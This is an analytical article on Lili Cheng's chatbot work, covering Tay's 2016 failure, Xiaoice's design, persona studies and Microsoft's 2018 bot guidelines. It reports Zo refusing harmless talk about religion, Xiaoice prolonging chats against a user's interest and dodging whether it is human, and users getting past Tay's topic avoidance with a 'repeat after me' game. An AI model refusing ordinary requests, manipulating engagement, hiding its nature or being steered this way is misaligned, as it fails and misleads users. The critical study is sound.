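# Lili Cheng on chatbot ethics and human-centered AI design

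## Cheng's early work and the failure of Tay, 1995 to 2016

Lili Cheng is a Microsoft executive and former architect who has worked on conversational software since 1995. A chatbot, or bot, is a program that people converse with in text or speech. Cheng ran one of the groups behind Tay, an experimental chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Microsoft withdrew it within a day, after users led it to post racist and sexist messages. Cheng has since discussed the design and release of chatbots in talks, interviews and articles, and now manages Microsoft's research laboratories in the Americas.

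### From buildings to chat rooms

Cheng worked on urban design and large building projects in Tokyo and Los Angeles for the firms Nihon Sekkei and Skidmore, Owings & Merrill, according to her official Microsoft biography, *Lili Cheng*. She moved to Apple in 1993, according to *Lili Cheng*, a profile on Women of IxD, a site about women in interaction design. At Apple, she developed QuickTime VR and QuickTime Conferencing.

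In 1995 Cheng joined Microsoft's Virtual Worlds Group, where she worked on Comic Chat, a program that drew online conversations as comic strips. Kurlander writes in *Comic Chat*, his history of the project, that he proposed the idea and wrote the first code in 1995, and that the group helped him turn it into a product. Microsoft released it in 1996. The program chose each character's pose from simple cues in the typed text. A message in capitals made the character shout, "LOL" made it laugh, and a sentence beginning with "I" made it point at itself. Users could override the pose with an "emotion wheel", which had a neutral face at its center and emotions around the rim. Moving the pointer outward made the emotion stronger. Comic Chat reached millions of users in 24 languages.

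Cheng then founded a social computing group at Microsoft Research and ran the user experience teams for Windows Vista. From 2009 to 2016 she ran FUSE (Future Social Experiences) Labs. One FUSE project, Bing Social, took in the full stream of Twitter and Facebook data and analyzed the links people shared, so her lab had handled large volumes of Twitter data well before Tay. She was later chief technology officer of Microsoft's Business Applications Group, where she created Copilot Studio. She is now Corporate Vice President and Managing Director of Microsoft Research Americas, which has labs in Redmond, New England, New York and Montreal.

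### What Microsoft wanted from chatbots

The chatbots of 2016 were much more limited than today's. In *Talking to Bots*, the communication scholars Neff and Nagy (2016) use Eliza, a 1960s program, as an example of earlier chatbots. Eliza found a keyword in the user's message, worked out its context and applied a rule to rephrase the message as a reply. Newer bots drew on large stores of recorded conversation. Tay and its Chinese predecessor, Xiaoice, searched such a store for similar exchanges and ranked the possible answers.

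In *Clippy's Back*, Bass (2016) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was betting heavily on this technology. The company's slogan was "conversation as a platform". People would type or speak requests to bots inside a messaging service instead of opening a separate app for each task. Popular Science's *Microsoft Thinks Everyone Should Have An Army Of Bots* gave the example of a customer talking to a bank's app as they would to a bank teller. Cheng made the same case in the outline of an October 2016 talk, published by Microsoft: "Human language is becoming the new user interface, bots the new apps".

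Her group built the Bot Framework, a toolkit that let outside developers build one bot and publish it on several chat services. According to VentureBeat, about 45,000 developers were using it by the autumn of 2016. Cheng told the outlet that there were far more chat apps than web browsers or mobile platforms, and that a small team would be less willing to experiment if it had to assign one developer to each app.

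### Tay's sixteen hours

Tay had a lighter purpose than the banking bots. Microsoft described it as research into "conversational understanding", as quoted in Ftrain's *Meet Tay*, and promised that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. It appeared on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. The designers gave it the persona of an American woman aged 18 to 24 and trained it partly on banter by improvisational comedians. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that the training also used anonymized public data and that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its language to each person. Tay told jokes, played games and commented on photographs. According to Fast Company, it called Cheng, who was 51, the "cougar in the room" when shown a selfie of her.

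Within hours, users found ways to make Tay post offensive material. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes one user who tried to provoke an anti-Semitic remark, but Tay replied only that it did not comment on such issues. The user then started a "repeat after me" game, in which the bot repeated what people typed, and Tay posted the remark under its own name. Another feature circled a face in a picture and put a caption over it, and people submitted pictures of Hitler. Members of the message boards 4chan and 8chan shared these tricks.

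Popular Science's *Here’s How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot* pointed out that some of the offensive tweets were Tay's own and not repetitions of what a user had said. Reports conflict on Tay's filters. Fortune (2016) wrote that Microsoft had apparently set no automated filters on racist labels or common expletives, while people at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that some filters for vulgarity were in place. The evasive first answer in BuzzFeed's example suggests that Tay had some defense against sensitive topics and that the game got around it.

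MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) put the number of Tay's tweets at more than 96,000 on 24 March. Neff and Nagy give about 93,000. Snopes (2016) noted that many offensive tweets were deleted, which may explain the difference. Either figure comes to roughly 6,000 tweets an hour over the sixteen hours before Microsoft took Tay offline, too many for staff to have read as they went out.

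In its first statement, e-mailed to reporters, Microsoft called Tay a machine learning project and conceded that "some of its responses are inappropriate". Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, gave a fuller apology on 25 March in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), writing that the company was "deeply sorry". He blamed a coordinated attack by some users on a vulnerability in the bot, and admitted "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Vanian (2016) observed in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that Lee did not say what the oversight was.

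On Wednesday 30 March, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during testing, and the bot posted about drugs before the company shut it down again, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. The same day, Nadella told developers that bots should be trustworthy, inclusive and respectful. "Tay was not up to these marks," he said, according to Business Insider's *Satya Nadella says Microsoft's rogue racist chatbot failed by its own standards*. NDTV (2016) reported that week that Microsoft still planned to reintroduce the bot. Microsoft never did, and later that year it released Zo, a more guarded successor.

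### Cheng's share in the project

Cheng's personal role in Tay is hard to determine. Fast Company names FUSE Labs as the place "where Tay was developed" and calls Tay one of her chatbots. Neff and Nagy credit FUSE Labs together with the team behind Bing, Microsoft's search engine. In 2016, Microsoft itself named its Technology and Research group and Bing, without mentioning FUSE. These accounts are compatible, since FUSE was then part of Microsoft Research, and Microsoft now lists Tay among Cheng's career projects. She therefore led a lab that played a substantial part in Tay, and she shares responsibility for it as a manager. None of these accounts establishes who chose the persona, approved the repeat game or decided to launch on Twitter, and Lee answered for the company.

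### What she said about it

Cheng gave her best-known comment to Ina Fried of Recode on 6 April 2016. In the passage quoted by Women of IxD, she said that Tay did not show that bots were bad, but that "more thought needs to be given to the humans who use them". She added that a large part of the work concerned human conversation and social norms. The remark implies that the people who build bots had given too little thought to users, though it can sound like a complaint about users. It does not identify a particular mistake.

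The Fast Company profile, also from April, covered her working habits. Asked about twenty years of projects, she said they had "all tended to be social, interactive, high risk, and ambiguous". That is a fair description of work in a research lab, but it is more concerning for a product on a public network, where much of the risk falls on strangers who never agreed to an experiment.

By the autumn Cheng had a more definite lesson, that a social bot should be given time to grow before a wide release. VentureBeat asked her whether Tay would return, in an interview that took place in October or early November 2016, judging by the news it mentions. She said Microsoft was running other experiments but wanted to "test it out first in a more private way", because such bots are not very good at first. In her view, good social software grows over time and develops unnaturally if a company pushes it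 too hard. She thought big companies found it harder than small ones to let anything grow quietly. She wanted room to release a bot experimentally, "make mistakes, learn where your kinks are" and build up a following. In the published interview she did not mention filters, the repeat game or the people Tay had insulted. She said she had felt inspired by Microsoft at the time.

She discussed Tay again on two podcasts, *Lili Cheng on bot personalities* with Bruner (2016) and the Financial Times' *Engineering your own chatbot* with Richard Waters (2017).

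Her advice on privacy conflicts with Lee's apology. Lee had argued that developers get AI right only through repeated trials with large numbers of users, "often in public forums", as quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft apologizes for 'critical oversight' following Tay's meltdown*. He also said the team stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions before the launch. If so, Tay had already had some private testing, and more of it would probably have missed the problem again unless a tester was trying to make the bot misbehave. Cheng's proposal does not specify who the early testers should be.

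Slow growth also lets a maker correct a bot while it runs, which is impossible at Tay's rate of 6,000 tweets an hour. An independent bot maker's experience supports Cheng here. Rob Dubbin ran a Twitter bot called Olivia Taters and deleted its offensive tweets by hand. He told the journalist Sarah Jeong, in an article excerpted by Boing Boing (2016), that the bot kept producing phrases that slipped past his filters, and that the job took "effort and policing at a small scale". He was astonished that anyone would let a bot tweet as fast as Tay did and expect no regrets.

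### The case that Tay's makers should have known

Many critics drew a simpler lesson, that Microsoft had shipped a badly designed product and that anyone familiar with chatbots or with Twitter could have predicted the result. Robert Hoffer, co-creator of SmarterChild, a popular messaging bot of the early 2000s, told The Daily Dot that people had tried to talk the bot into sex. Microsoft had bought the company behind SmarterChild in 2007. Neff and Nagy also cite a 2001 study that found that users dominated chatbots and were rude to them.

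The game developer Zoe Quinn, whom Tay insulted by name, wrote that designers who do not ask "how could this be used to hurt someone" have failed. Caroline Sinders, who researches online harassment, said that a bot has a design flaw if people can teach it to be racist. She thought it a large oversight to put one on Twitter, given the site's history of abuse against women. Some remedies looked easy. Model View Culture's *Artificial Intelligence and the Virtual/IRL Divide* quotes the bot maker Parker Higgins as saying that blocking slurs takes "one more line" of code. It also notes that Xiaoice had a team that screened out objectionable material, so Microsoft already knew how to take such precautions.

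Independent bot makers routinely took such precautions. In a discussion that Sinders led for Autostraddle, Darius Kazemi described his bot Two Headlines, which makes jokes by swapping the subject of one news headline into another. Some followers liked the results that put a man in a dress, but Kazemi considered those jokes transphobic. He therefore added a step that estimates the gender of each name from a database and discards any joke in which the genders differ. *What does it mean to build bots ethically?* (Rosenberg, 2016) quotes him as saying that he makes his bots seem "as inhuman and alien as possible", because an ugly remark hurts less from something that does not resemble a person. Tay's designers had given it a humanlike persona. The essay *Ethical bot-making*, by mewo2, adds that a person who makes an off-color joke can correct it and move on, while a bot may repeat it hundreds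 of times a day for years.

Some critics doubted that better safeguards would have been enough. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who had his own Twitter bot, told Popular Science that people could get most reply bots to produce inflammatory tweets and that the owners could not control this. MIT Technology Review (2016) argued that obvious fixes, such as lists of banned words or a human moderator, missed the root problem, which was that Tay did not understand what it was saying. The most careful argument came from Allison Parrish, a poet and programmer in the Autostraddle discussion, who said that harm in language comes from intention and context. Since a program has little to work with except the surface of the words, she argued, no bot will be harmless all the time. She concluded that nobody should launch a bot as open-ended as Tay and then leave it alone. Comic Chat had also relied on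 surface cues, but a person wrote every line, and a mistake could only produce a wrong facial expression.

The critics have the stronger argument about the repeat game. It was a specific feature that republished strangers' words under Microsoft's name, and a few minutes of hostile testing would have exposed the problem. Their case is weaker for the tweets Tay composed itself, because a word filter does not catch a hateful sentence made of ordinary words. Cheng's reading fits both kinds of failure only because it is so general. "More thought" about users would have included the question Quinn asked, and Cheng did not say why her colleagues had failed to ask it.

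### How users explained Tay's behavior

To study how people responded to Tay, Neff and Nagy collected 1,000 tweets about its actions or personality, each from a different user and posted between 23 March and 6 April 2016. Both read the tweets for recurring themes, sorted them by wording and tone, and then met to compare impressions and look for blind spots.

Users mostly explained Tay's behavior in one of two ways. Some saw Tay as a victim, a naive learner that reflected Twitter, millennials or humanity at large. They put all the blame on people and treated the technology as neutral until somebody corrupted it. Others saw Tay as a threat, a sign that technology was slipping out of human control, and compared it to Skynet, the Terminator and Frankenstein's monster. Neff and Nagy found neither explanation satisfactory. They proposed the term "symbiotic agency" for cases in which a system's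 design and use together produce its behavior, so that nobody can attribute the behavior wholly to either one. Tay's makers had imagined a fun companion for young people, while many users imagined a machine that recorded what society really thinks and treated it accordingly.

This gives Cheng's April remark some support, because users' beliefs about the bot did shape what it became. It also counts against the part of Lee's apology that blamed an attack. However, the study does not report how many tweets fell under each theme, people who post under a hashtag are not typical users, and the study explicitly did not aim to explain why Tay became antisocial. It reports that functionally similar code behaved well on Chinese networks but turned racist in front of American users, and attributes this to more than the technical differences between the platforms. That comparison is weaker if Xiaoice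 had people screening its output and Tay did not, because the two bots would then have differed in their safeguards as well as their audiences.

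## Personality in chatbots, 2016 to 2018

Tay had a vivid persona and no task beyond conversation. By 2018, Cheng believed that how much personality a bot has should depend on its setting and purpose.

### When a bot needs a persona

In August 2018, Cheng appeared on a podcast from Intercom, which sells customer-messaging software. In the interview, *Microsoft's Lili Cheng on making bots more human*, Risman asked her whether every bot should have a personality. "It definitely depends on the context," she replied.

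Her first example was a translator bot with almost no personality. Skype users could add it to a conversation to translate between their languages in real time. She said a personality might disrupt the exchange, so the bot should work in the background.

Microsoft helped the American insurer Progressive build a bot with the character of Flo, the cheerful saleswoman in its advertising. Customers already knew Flo's tone and would expect it. Cheng thought the character could shift a little for teenagers, for older people or for Facebook, as a person's manner does. But a very sociable bot would be "inappropriate" in a business setting, and a stodgy business persona would be just as wrong in a social one.

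Cheng advised companies to start from their existing brand voice. She also suggested asking what the conversation is for. An insurer may want to give customers an answer as quickly as possible, while an entertainment site may want them to stay and talk.

Cheng's advice about tone is sensible, but it would not have prevented Tay's failure. Tay's persona, a joking young woman, suited Twitter well enough, and users still made the bot abusive. Cheng's rule addresses what customers expect, but not how much damage a persona can do when the bot goes wrong. The bot maker Darius Kazemi had that damage in mind when he made his bots seem alien.

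Some of Cheng's practical advice to Risman applies to any bot. Designers should think about pace, because an instant reply can feel unnatural when no person types that fast. If the system needs time to look something up, it should tell the user that an answer is coming. A drawback she did not discuss is that a deliberate pause also makes a bot seem more human than it is.

People who text often send two messages in a row and get a reply to the first when they wanted an answer to the second. Friends quickly clarify what they meant, and Cheng wanted bots to give users a similar way to correct misunderstandings. She also described two options for handling local language. A company can write the dialogue by hand in its main languages, so that the slang fits, or use machine translation, which is cheaper. Microsoft was working on custom dictionaries to improve the machine translations.

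### How Xiaoice works

Cheng told Risman that Microsoft had pushed personality furthest with Xiaoice, a social chatbot that her colleagues in Asia developed and the company released in China in May 2014. She had used it as her main example of success since 2016. Her keynote that year at an artificial intelligence conference in New York, listed as O'Reilly's *Humanizing AI development*, was advertised as covering lessons from China and Xiaoice. That September, she discussed the bot with Bruner, as well as Microsoft's aim of making conversations playful and engaging. She explained why this is difficult in a 2018 talk for the memory-chip maker Micron, saying that people "aren't binary" and are "messy," according to Micron's *Conversational AI* (2019).

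Those colleagues explain in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li et al., 2018) that they chose the persona after analyzing the conversations of millions of people. They marked people as "desired" models if their messages contained no swearing, bullying or similar content, and most of these people were young women. They therefore made Xiaoice an 18-year-old girl who is always reliable, sympathetic and affectionate. The data could justify making the bot polite, but the designers themselves chose to make it an affectionate teenage girl. They gave the bot different personas in other regions, which fits Cheng's advice about local audiences.

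At each turn, Xiaoice's dialogue manager chooses an action by applying a policy to the current state of the conversation. The policy's upper level selects a skill, such as open conversation, commenting on a picture or reporting the weather, and its lower level selects a reply within that skill. Xiaoice had 230 skills by 2018.

An "empathetic computing" module prepares each message for this choice. It fills in missing context, for instance by replacing "him" with the name of the singer under discussion. It then labels the topic and the user's intention, opinion and mood, and adds details from the user's profile, such as age and interests. It also specifies, in the same terms, what kind of reply would suit both the user and the persona.

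For open conversation, the system gathers candidate replies from three sources:

- a database of exchanges between people online and of Xiaoice's own past conversations, which alone supplied 70% of its replies
- a neural network trained on that database, which can respond on topics the database does not cover
- sentences from public lectures and news articles

A ranking model scores the candidate replies, and the system picks at random from those that score above a threshold. Zhou and colleagues trained the model on replies that people had rated from 0 to 2. A 0 meant the reply would probably end the conversation, a 1 that it would keep the conversation going, and a 2 that it was empathetic and would drive the conversation forward. For a user who had failed an exam, "try it next time" was rated 1, while a joke that the user could at least stop wondering about the result was rated 2.

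Xiaoice is meant to listen while the user is absorbed in a subject and to take the lead when the conversation stalls. A classifier is used at every turn to determine whether to change the topic, based on whether the system has fallen back on a stock reply, whether its planned reply merely repeats the user, and whether the user's messages have become bland, such as "OK" or "go on". If a change seems due, another model ranks possible topics by their relevance, freshness and popularity, the user's interests, and how often other users have taken them up.

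Xiaoice does not try to answer every question, according to Microsoft's *Much more than a chatbot*. When it finds no good reply, it may ask what the user thinks or suggest another topic. The same behavior would be irritating in an insurer's bot, which illustrates Cheng's point that the setting matters.

### What the numbers measure

Zhou and colleagues measure Xiaoice's success by the average number of conversation turns per session (CPS), and they designed the whole system to maximize it over the long term. The first version of Xiaoice averaged 5, and the versions from August 2016 onward averaged 23. Digital assistants averaged 1 to 3, and conversations between people averaged 9 in the team's study.

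A long conversation is not necessarily a good one, which the team partly anticipated. A bot can prolong a chat by repeatedly asking what the user means, but people then stop coming back, so the team averaged CPS over one to six months. The team also added practical skills that shorten conversations. These precautions make CPS a better measure of whether people enjoy the bot and return to it, but they do not show that users are better off.

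In one of the paper's examples, a user complained of boredom and said he was going to bed. Xiaoice brought up a song by a singer it had mentioned earlier, and the conversation continued. The paper presents this as the topic manager working well, but going to sleep might have been better for the user.

The longest text conversation on record, in China, lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and ran to 7,151 turns. The team limited sessions to 30 minutes to force such users to take breaks. It also acknowledged that Xiaoice's "superhuman 'perfect' personality" could create unrealistic expectations and that users might become addicted. Its remedy was to make sure users always knew they were talking to a machine. Yet in the paper's first sample conversation, a user asks whether Xiaoice is human, and the bot replies that he will find out by chatting more.

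In 2015 Hsiao-Wuen Hon of Microsoft told GeekWire that much of the time Xiaoice "just wants to be your friend". Oren Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told the same outlet that software companions met a real need but had potential downsides, and pointed to the film *Her*. Business Insider's *Microsoft taught a computer to make 'chit chat'* reported that users could also buy products from the retailer JD.com by talking to Xiaoice. The Japanese version, Rinna, sent out shop coupons, and Zhou and colleagues report that these led to purchases more often than ordinary advertising did.

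Claims about Xiaoice's audience vary by date and counting method. About two weeks before Tay's release, Fortune (2016) reported 40 million followers on the Chinese network Weibo, of whom 15 million were chatting with the bot. Later that month Peter Lee of Microsoft wrote that it had some 40 million users. Zhou and colleagues give 150 million active users for August 2016, 500 million for August 2017 and 660 million for July 2018. Micron, summarizing Cheng's 2018 talk, described a WeChat bot with more than 650 million users. If this is the same count, the description is misleading, because the 660 million were spread over more than 40 platforms in five countries. Zhou and colleagues also define active users as subscribed users, so their total may include many people who rarely talked to the bot.

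### Why Xiaoice escaped Tay's fate

Xiaoice's success may owe something to Chinese censorship. A commentary published by Santa Clara University the week after Tay's failure quoted Peter Bright of Ars Technica, who noted that Chinese censors delete forbidden messages and that users restrain themselves for fear of losing their accounts. Nobody could teach Xiaoice about the Tiananmen Square massacre, he wrote, because the messages would disappear.

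Censorship probably does not fully explain Xiaoice's success. Microsoft also filtered inappropriate content out of Xiaoice's reply database and wrote responses by hand for improper messages. The Japanese version operated outside China's censorship system, although Zhou and colleagues do not report whether anyone tried to corrupt it as users had corrupted Tay. Censorship, filters and persona may each have protected Xiaoice, so its success is a less certain lesson for other countries than the title of Cheng's keynote implied.

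A group at Stanford University examined one further difference, the way Microsoft described the two bots. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to plan a trip with what they believed was a chatbot. In fact, trained customer-support workers typed the replies, without knowing what each participant had read about the bot beforehand. The description compared it to one of four figures:

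| | Low competence | High competence |
|---|---|---|
| **High warmth** | toddler | trained professional travel assistant |
| **Low warmth** | inexperienced teenager | shrewd travel executive |

A fifth group read no comparison. After excluding people who suspected a human, the team had 140 participants.

Participants who expected little competence were happier with the service than those who expected high competence. On a five-point scale, they were more willing to keep using the bot (an average of 4.25 against 3.42) and to cooperate with it (4.39 against 3.69). Khadpe and colleagues attribute this to a contrast effect, in which people judge a service by the gap between what they expected and what they got. However, people cooperated more readily with a bot described as warm (4.23 against 3.85) and wrote more to it, though they were no more willing to keep using it.

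A second experiment, with 120 people, tested five warm descriptions of increasing competence. Only the bot described as a toddler gained a clear advantage. In a third experiment, 80 people read a description without using the bot, and the preference reversed: interest in trying it averaged 2.95 for high competence and 1.50 for low. A bot that seems expert therefore attracts people and then disappoints them. Cheng's advice to match a bot's personality to the brand does not address this problem, because most brands want to seem expert.

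The team then asked 50 people to rate the published descriptions of five real chatbots. Tay's profile, which advertised "zero chill", scored high on competence and very low on warmth. Xiaoice's description, which included the phrase "sympathetic ear", scored as warm. These ratings are consistent with what happened to the two bots, but five cases are too few to rule out other explanations. Mitsuku, another of the five, also scored as warm, but up to 30% of the messages it received were antisocial. The team attributes this to its very high perceived competence and warns against concluding that descriptions alone were responsible for any of these outcomes. The experiments measured how willing ordinary participants were to cooperate over 15 to 20 minutes, so they reveal little about people who set out to sabotage a bot.

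### Persona in newer chatbots

Language models have since made a chatbot's persona much easier to change, so researchers can test Cheng's claim about context more directly. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 with sliders for eight traits. Each person discussed a stressful deadline, a nightmare and a problem with leading a team, and could adjust one trait after each exchange.

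Helpfulness mattered most in all three tasks, but preferences varied with the task. For the nightmare, 58% settled on a persona that was thoughtful and engaging as well as helpful. For the leadership problem, 58% settled on a steadier helper. For the deadline, about 47% wanted a lively partner, while 38% chose a calm assistant that scored high only on helpfulness, much like Cheng's translator.

These results support her view, although some traits are welcome everywhere. But the test was fairly narrow, because all three tasks were conversations about a personal difficulty. Participants also trusted this chatbot more than they trusted AI in general, but the sliders may not be the reason, because Jayasiriwardene and colleagues had no comparison group with a fixed persona.

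Warmth by itself may not earn trust. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied an assistant's warmth and its use of the user's background among about 400 people and found no significant difference in trust between the conditions. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used instructions for rewriting a model's answers in a caring, informal tone that validated the user's feelings while keeping every fact the same. Models trained to be warm still became less reliable and more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Cheng had argued for a plain translator because a character might interrupt the conversation. A stronger reason is that a friendly manner can make the answers less accurate.

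## The 2018 guidelines on trust, abuse and responsibility

On 14 November 2018, three months after discussing how a bot should sound in the Intercom interview, Cheng announced ten voluntary guidelines on the responsibilities to the public of developers of conversational AI, the technology behind chatbots and voice assistants. She introduced them in a blog post, *Microsoft introduces guidelines for developing responsible conversational AI* (2018), and the guidelines themselves are in Microsoft's *Responsible bots* (2018). *Summary and resources*, a later Microsoft training page, credits the document to Cheng, but she wrote that "we" had developed it from work across the company and feedback from customers and partners.

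### Cheng's case for trust

Cheng argued that people will not use technology they do not trust. She told companies to think of a bot as an extension of their brand, because it talks to customers on the company's behalf. Customers who lose trust in the bot may stop trusting the company too. Developers should therefore consider how people will use a bot, and how to prevent abuse, from the start of the design.

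She said the guidelines drew on lessons from Comic Chat, from Microsoft's voice assistant Cortana and from Zo, the successor to Tay. She did not mention Tay itself, but VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* reported that week that ethical bot building had been "top of mind" at Microsoft since Tay's release.

Microsoft also had a commercial interest in the subject. On the same day, it announced that it was buying XOXCO, which made tools for building bots. According to Packt Hub, more than 360,000 developers were then using Microsoft's Bot Framework.

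Cheng's argument gives a company a selfish reason to be careful, which may persuade managers who would ignore a moral appeal. It works less well when the people harmed are not customers and have no business to withdraw, as with Zoe Quinn, whom Microsoft's Tay insulted by name. A bot can also win trust that it does not deserve. The guidelines are more useful in such cases because most of them concern what the bot does rather than how people feel about it.

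### The guidelines applied to a pizza bot

Cheng used the example of a pizza-ordering bot only to explain why a bot should stay on its subject, but the example also helps show what the other guidelines mean in practice.

The first guideline is to define the bot's purpose and take special care with "consequential" uses, which in Packt Hub's summary include access to health care, education, employment and finance. A pizza bot's purpose, for example, is to take an order and arrange delivery. Once the developers have written that down, they can list the questions the bot must answer and recognize the ones it should not answer.

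The next guideline is transparency. Users should know that they are dealing with a bot and be able to find out easily what it cannot do and what may happen if it makes a mistake. Cheng added that bots, like people, can make mistakes. The pizza bot would introduce itself as an automated ordering service and ask customers to check the order before paying. This notice is more important when a bot has a humanlike persona.

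The third guideline covers handing the conversation to a person, and the fourth covers cultural norms and misuse. Cheng wanted the pizza bot to avoid race, gender, religion and politics, and she recommended the Bot Framework's classifiers for detecting offensive text. A later Microsoft training text, *Design your bot so that it respects relevant cultural norms*, advises developers to filter both users' messages and the bot's replies. If a customer types a slur, the pizza bot should recognize it, check its own reply the same way, and return to the order. Filtering replies is the more important safeguard against a trick like Tay's repeat game.

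The same text recommends a code of conduct for users, a way to report abuse, and human moderators for doubtful cases. Microsoft warns that keeping a bot to its task reduces the risk of offense but doesn't remove it. Open conversation is riskier because it requires much more prepared content and monitoring.

Reliability is the fifth guideline. AI systems are probabilistic and will sometimes be wrong, so developers should set measures of reliability and review them as new people use the bot. Microsoft's *Ensure your bot is reliable* tells developers to decide early what error rate they can accept. A bot for army recruitment needs a much lower error rate than one that helps people choose socks.

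Developers also need records that let them trace a mistake to its cause, and Cheng recommended a Microsoft monitoring product for this. If a customer asks for a pizza without onions and gets one with extra onions, the record should show what the customer typed, how the bot interpreted it and what the bot sent to the kitchen. Microsoft cautions that users often break a bot within days or even minutes of release, in ways its testers never imagined.

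Four guidelines concern the people who use the bot and their data:

- **Fairness.** Microsoft's *Ensure your bot treats people fairly* asks developers to examine the data that a bot consumes and produces, and to build diverse teams. The pizza bot should understand an order equally well in different dialects.
- **Privacy.** A bot should collect only what it needs, according to Microsoft's *Make sure your bot respects users' privacy*, and let users see and delete what it holds. The pizza bot needs an address, and the customer should be able to erase it.
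- **Security.** Dynamics Consultants' *Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, a software vendor's paraphrase of the guidelines, recommends checking users' identity, watching for abnormal account activity and reviewing security regularly. A stranger should not be able to order with a customer's saved card.
- **Accessibility.** Microsoft's *Make your bot accessible* sets a demanding test, that customers with disabilities can use the bot as effectively as anyone else. Developers should include disabled people in testing before launch. The pizza bot should work with a screen reader and without a mouse.

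Some of this advice conflicts. Detailed error records help developers repair a bot, but they also preserve conversations that a customer may want erased. When privacy and service conflict, Microsoft favors giving the user control. Developers who follow that advice will find some faults harder to trace.

The last guideline is to accept responsibility. Dynamics Consultants explain that developers must answer for their bots' actions because bots are many years from being able to do so themselves, if they ever will be. Microsoft's wording is "You are responsible for your bot's actions." This is firmer than Peter Lee's apology for Tay, which put part of the blame on users. Neither wording divides the responsibility among the developer, the pizza company that commissioned the bot and the firm that supplied the toolkit.

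### The person in the loop

Cheng had explained the transfer to a human most fully in her August interview with Risman. She called it "person in the loop" and said it was one of the most common things companies added to a bot. Most companies lack the vast records of customer behavior that Microsoft, Amazon or Google have, so their bots will get many requests they cannot handle. She wanted those requests to go to an employee. She saw bots and people as parts of one system, in which bots would do the repetitive work and people would deal with new, ambiguous or complex problems.

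She also warned companies not to let the technology limit what customers ask for. If a bot can do only one thing, its owner may never learn what else people want, and customers may stop asking. Three months later she advised developers to make a bot stick to what it was designed to do. The two pieces of advice are compatible if the bot can recognize a reasonable request outside its task. A pizza bot that is asked about catering a wedding should pass the question to the staff, who then learn that customers want catering.

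Cheng gave a different reason for involving people when the stakes were higher. In the interview, the aim was to avoid losing a customer. In the announcement, she wrote about bots that help people with employment, money, physical health or mental well-being, and told developers to stop and ask whether people should be involved "to provide judgement, expertise and empathy".

That is a stronger reason, and it may require a different design. The pizza bot can wait until it fails before transferring the customer to a person, because a mistake usually results in a bad dinner. A bot that discusses a loan or a medical symptom may give a wrong answer without the software or the user detecting the error, so nothing triggers a transfer. A person would then have to review some answers that seem good. Cheng raised the question but didn't say which decisions need such a review. Even the pizza bot can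 get a medical question, such as whether a topping is safe for someone with a nut allergy.

Microsoft has also given inconsistent advice about who decides when to transfer. According to Packt Hub's summary of the 2018 guidelines, a bot should be able to hand over the conversation as soon as the user asks, because people who feel trapped quickly lose trust in the company. In its later training text on reliability, Microsoft says a system need not immediately satisfy every demand to talk to a human, although the design should accommodate people who do not want to deal with a bot. It suggests using software that estimates a user's mood to help decide when to transfer. The earlier rule is better for users because it does not depend on the bot correctly detecting its own failure.

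### Zo and the cost of avoiding topics

Microsoft programmed Zo, a chatbot active from 2016 to 2019, to avoid politics and religion. When a Quartz reporter told it, "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim," Zo gave replies such as "i really have no interest in chatting about religion", according to Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*. When she left out the reference to being Muslim, Zo sympathized and asked what had happened. It also ended the subject when users mentioned Jews, Arabs or the Middle East, whatever the context.

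The restriction therefore failed a user who had said nothing offensive and needed a kind reply more than most. It also treated a person's identity as a controversial topic. A Microsoft spokesperson told Quartz that Zo was an experiment in making social chatbots helpful, and that the company was using "checks and balances" to do so safely and respectfully.

The restriction also didn't reliably prevent Zo from making controversial statements. In 2017 it told a reporter that the Quran was "very violent", according to BuzzFeed News' *Microsoft's Chatbot Zo Calls The Quran Violent*, and it offered an opinion on the capture of Osama bin Laden. Microsoft said it had taken action to eliminate such replies. Zo could reject a harmless message about religion and still produce a hostile one. Both failures are consistent with Allison Parrish's point that bots have little more than surface wording to work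 with.

Cheng's pizza example makes avoidance look easier than it is. Customers rarely need to discuss religion to order a pizza, but one may well ask whether the sausage is halal. A filter that blocks religious terms would reject that question, even though answering it is part of taking the order. Avoidance was harder for Zo, because its task was friendly conversation, and religion and politics are part of people's lives. Avoidance suits a bot with a narrow purpose, but even then it should depend on what the customer is trying to do, not on particular words.

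Microsoft's later training text is more cautious than Cheng's example. It recommends avoiding controversial topics "as entirely as possible" and lists harassment and bullying as sensitive subjects. A developer who applied that list literally would build a bot that ignored the bullied user.

Other researchers wanted bots to handle such conversations better. *Let's Talk About Race* (Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor, 2018) traced chatbots' difficulty with race to biased databases, language processing that concentrates on sentence structure, and learning systems that are hard to inspect. O'Hara worked at Microsoft Research, so one of the company's own researchers was arguing for more capable bots in the same year that it advised developers to avoid the subject. The two positions differ mainly in timing, because a company releasing a bot in 2018 had to use the language technology available, and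 a polite refusal was safer than an improvised opinion about race.

Another safeguard restricts what a bot learns instead of what people may discuss. Lauren Kunze, who heads Pandorabots, the company behind the chatbot Mitsuku, described it to Quartz in remarks quoted in Mind Matters' *The New Politically Correct Chatbot Was Worse?*. Mitsuku could remember details within one conversation, but a human supervisor had to approve anything it would use with everyone. Kunze said 4chan users had organized several attempts to corrupt it and failed. This safeguard helps keep users from teaching a bot harmful things without making it reject a user who mentions religion, but it would not have stopped Tay's repeat game, which required no learning.

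### What Microsoft could enforce

Cheng described the guidelines as work in progress and wrote, "These guidelines are just that – guidelines." Dynamics Consultants, however, introduced them as ten guidelines that developers "must follow".

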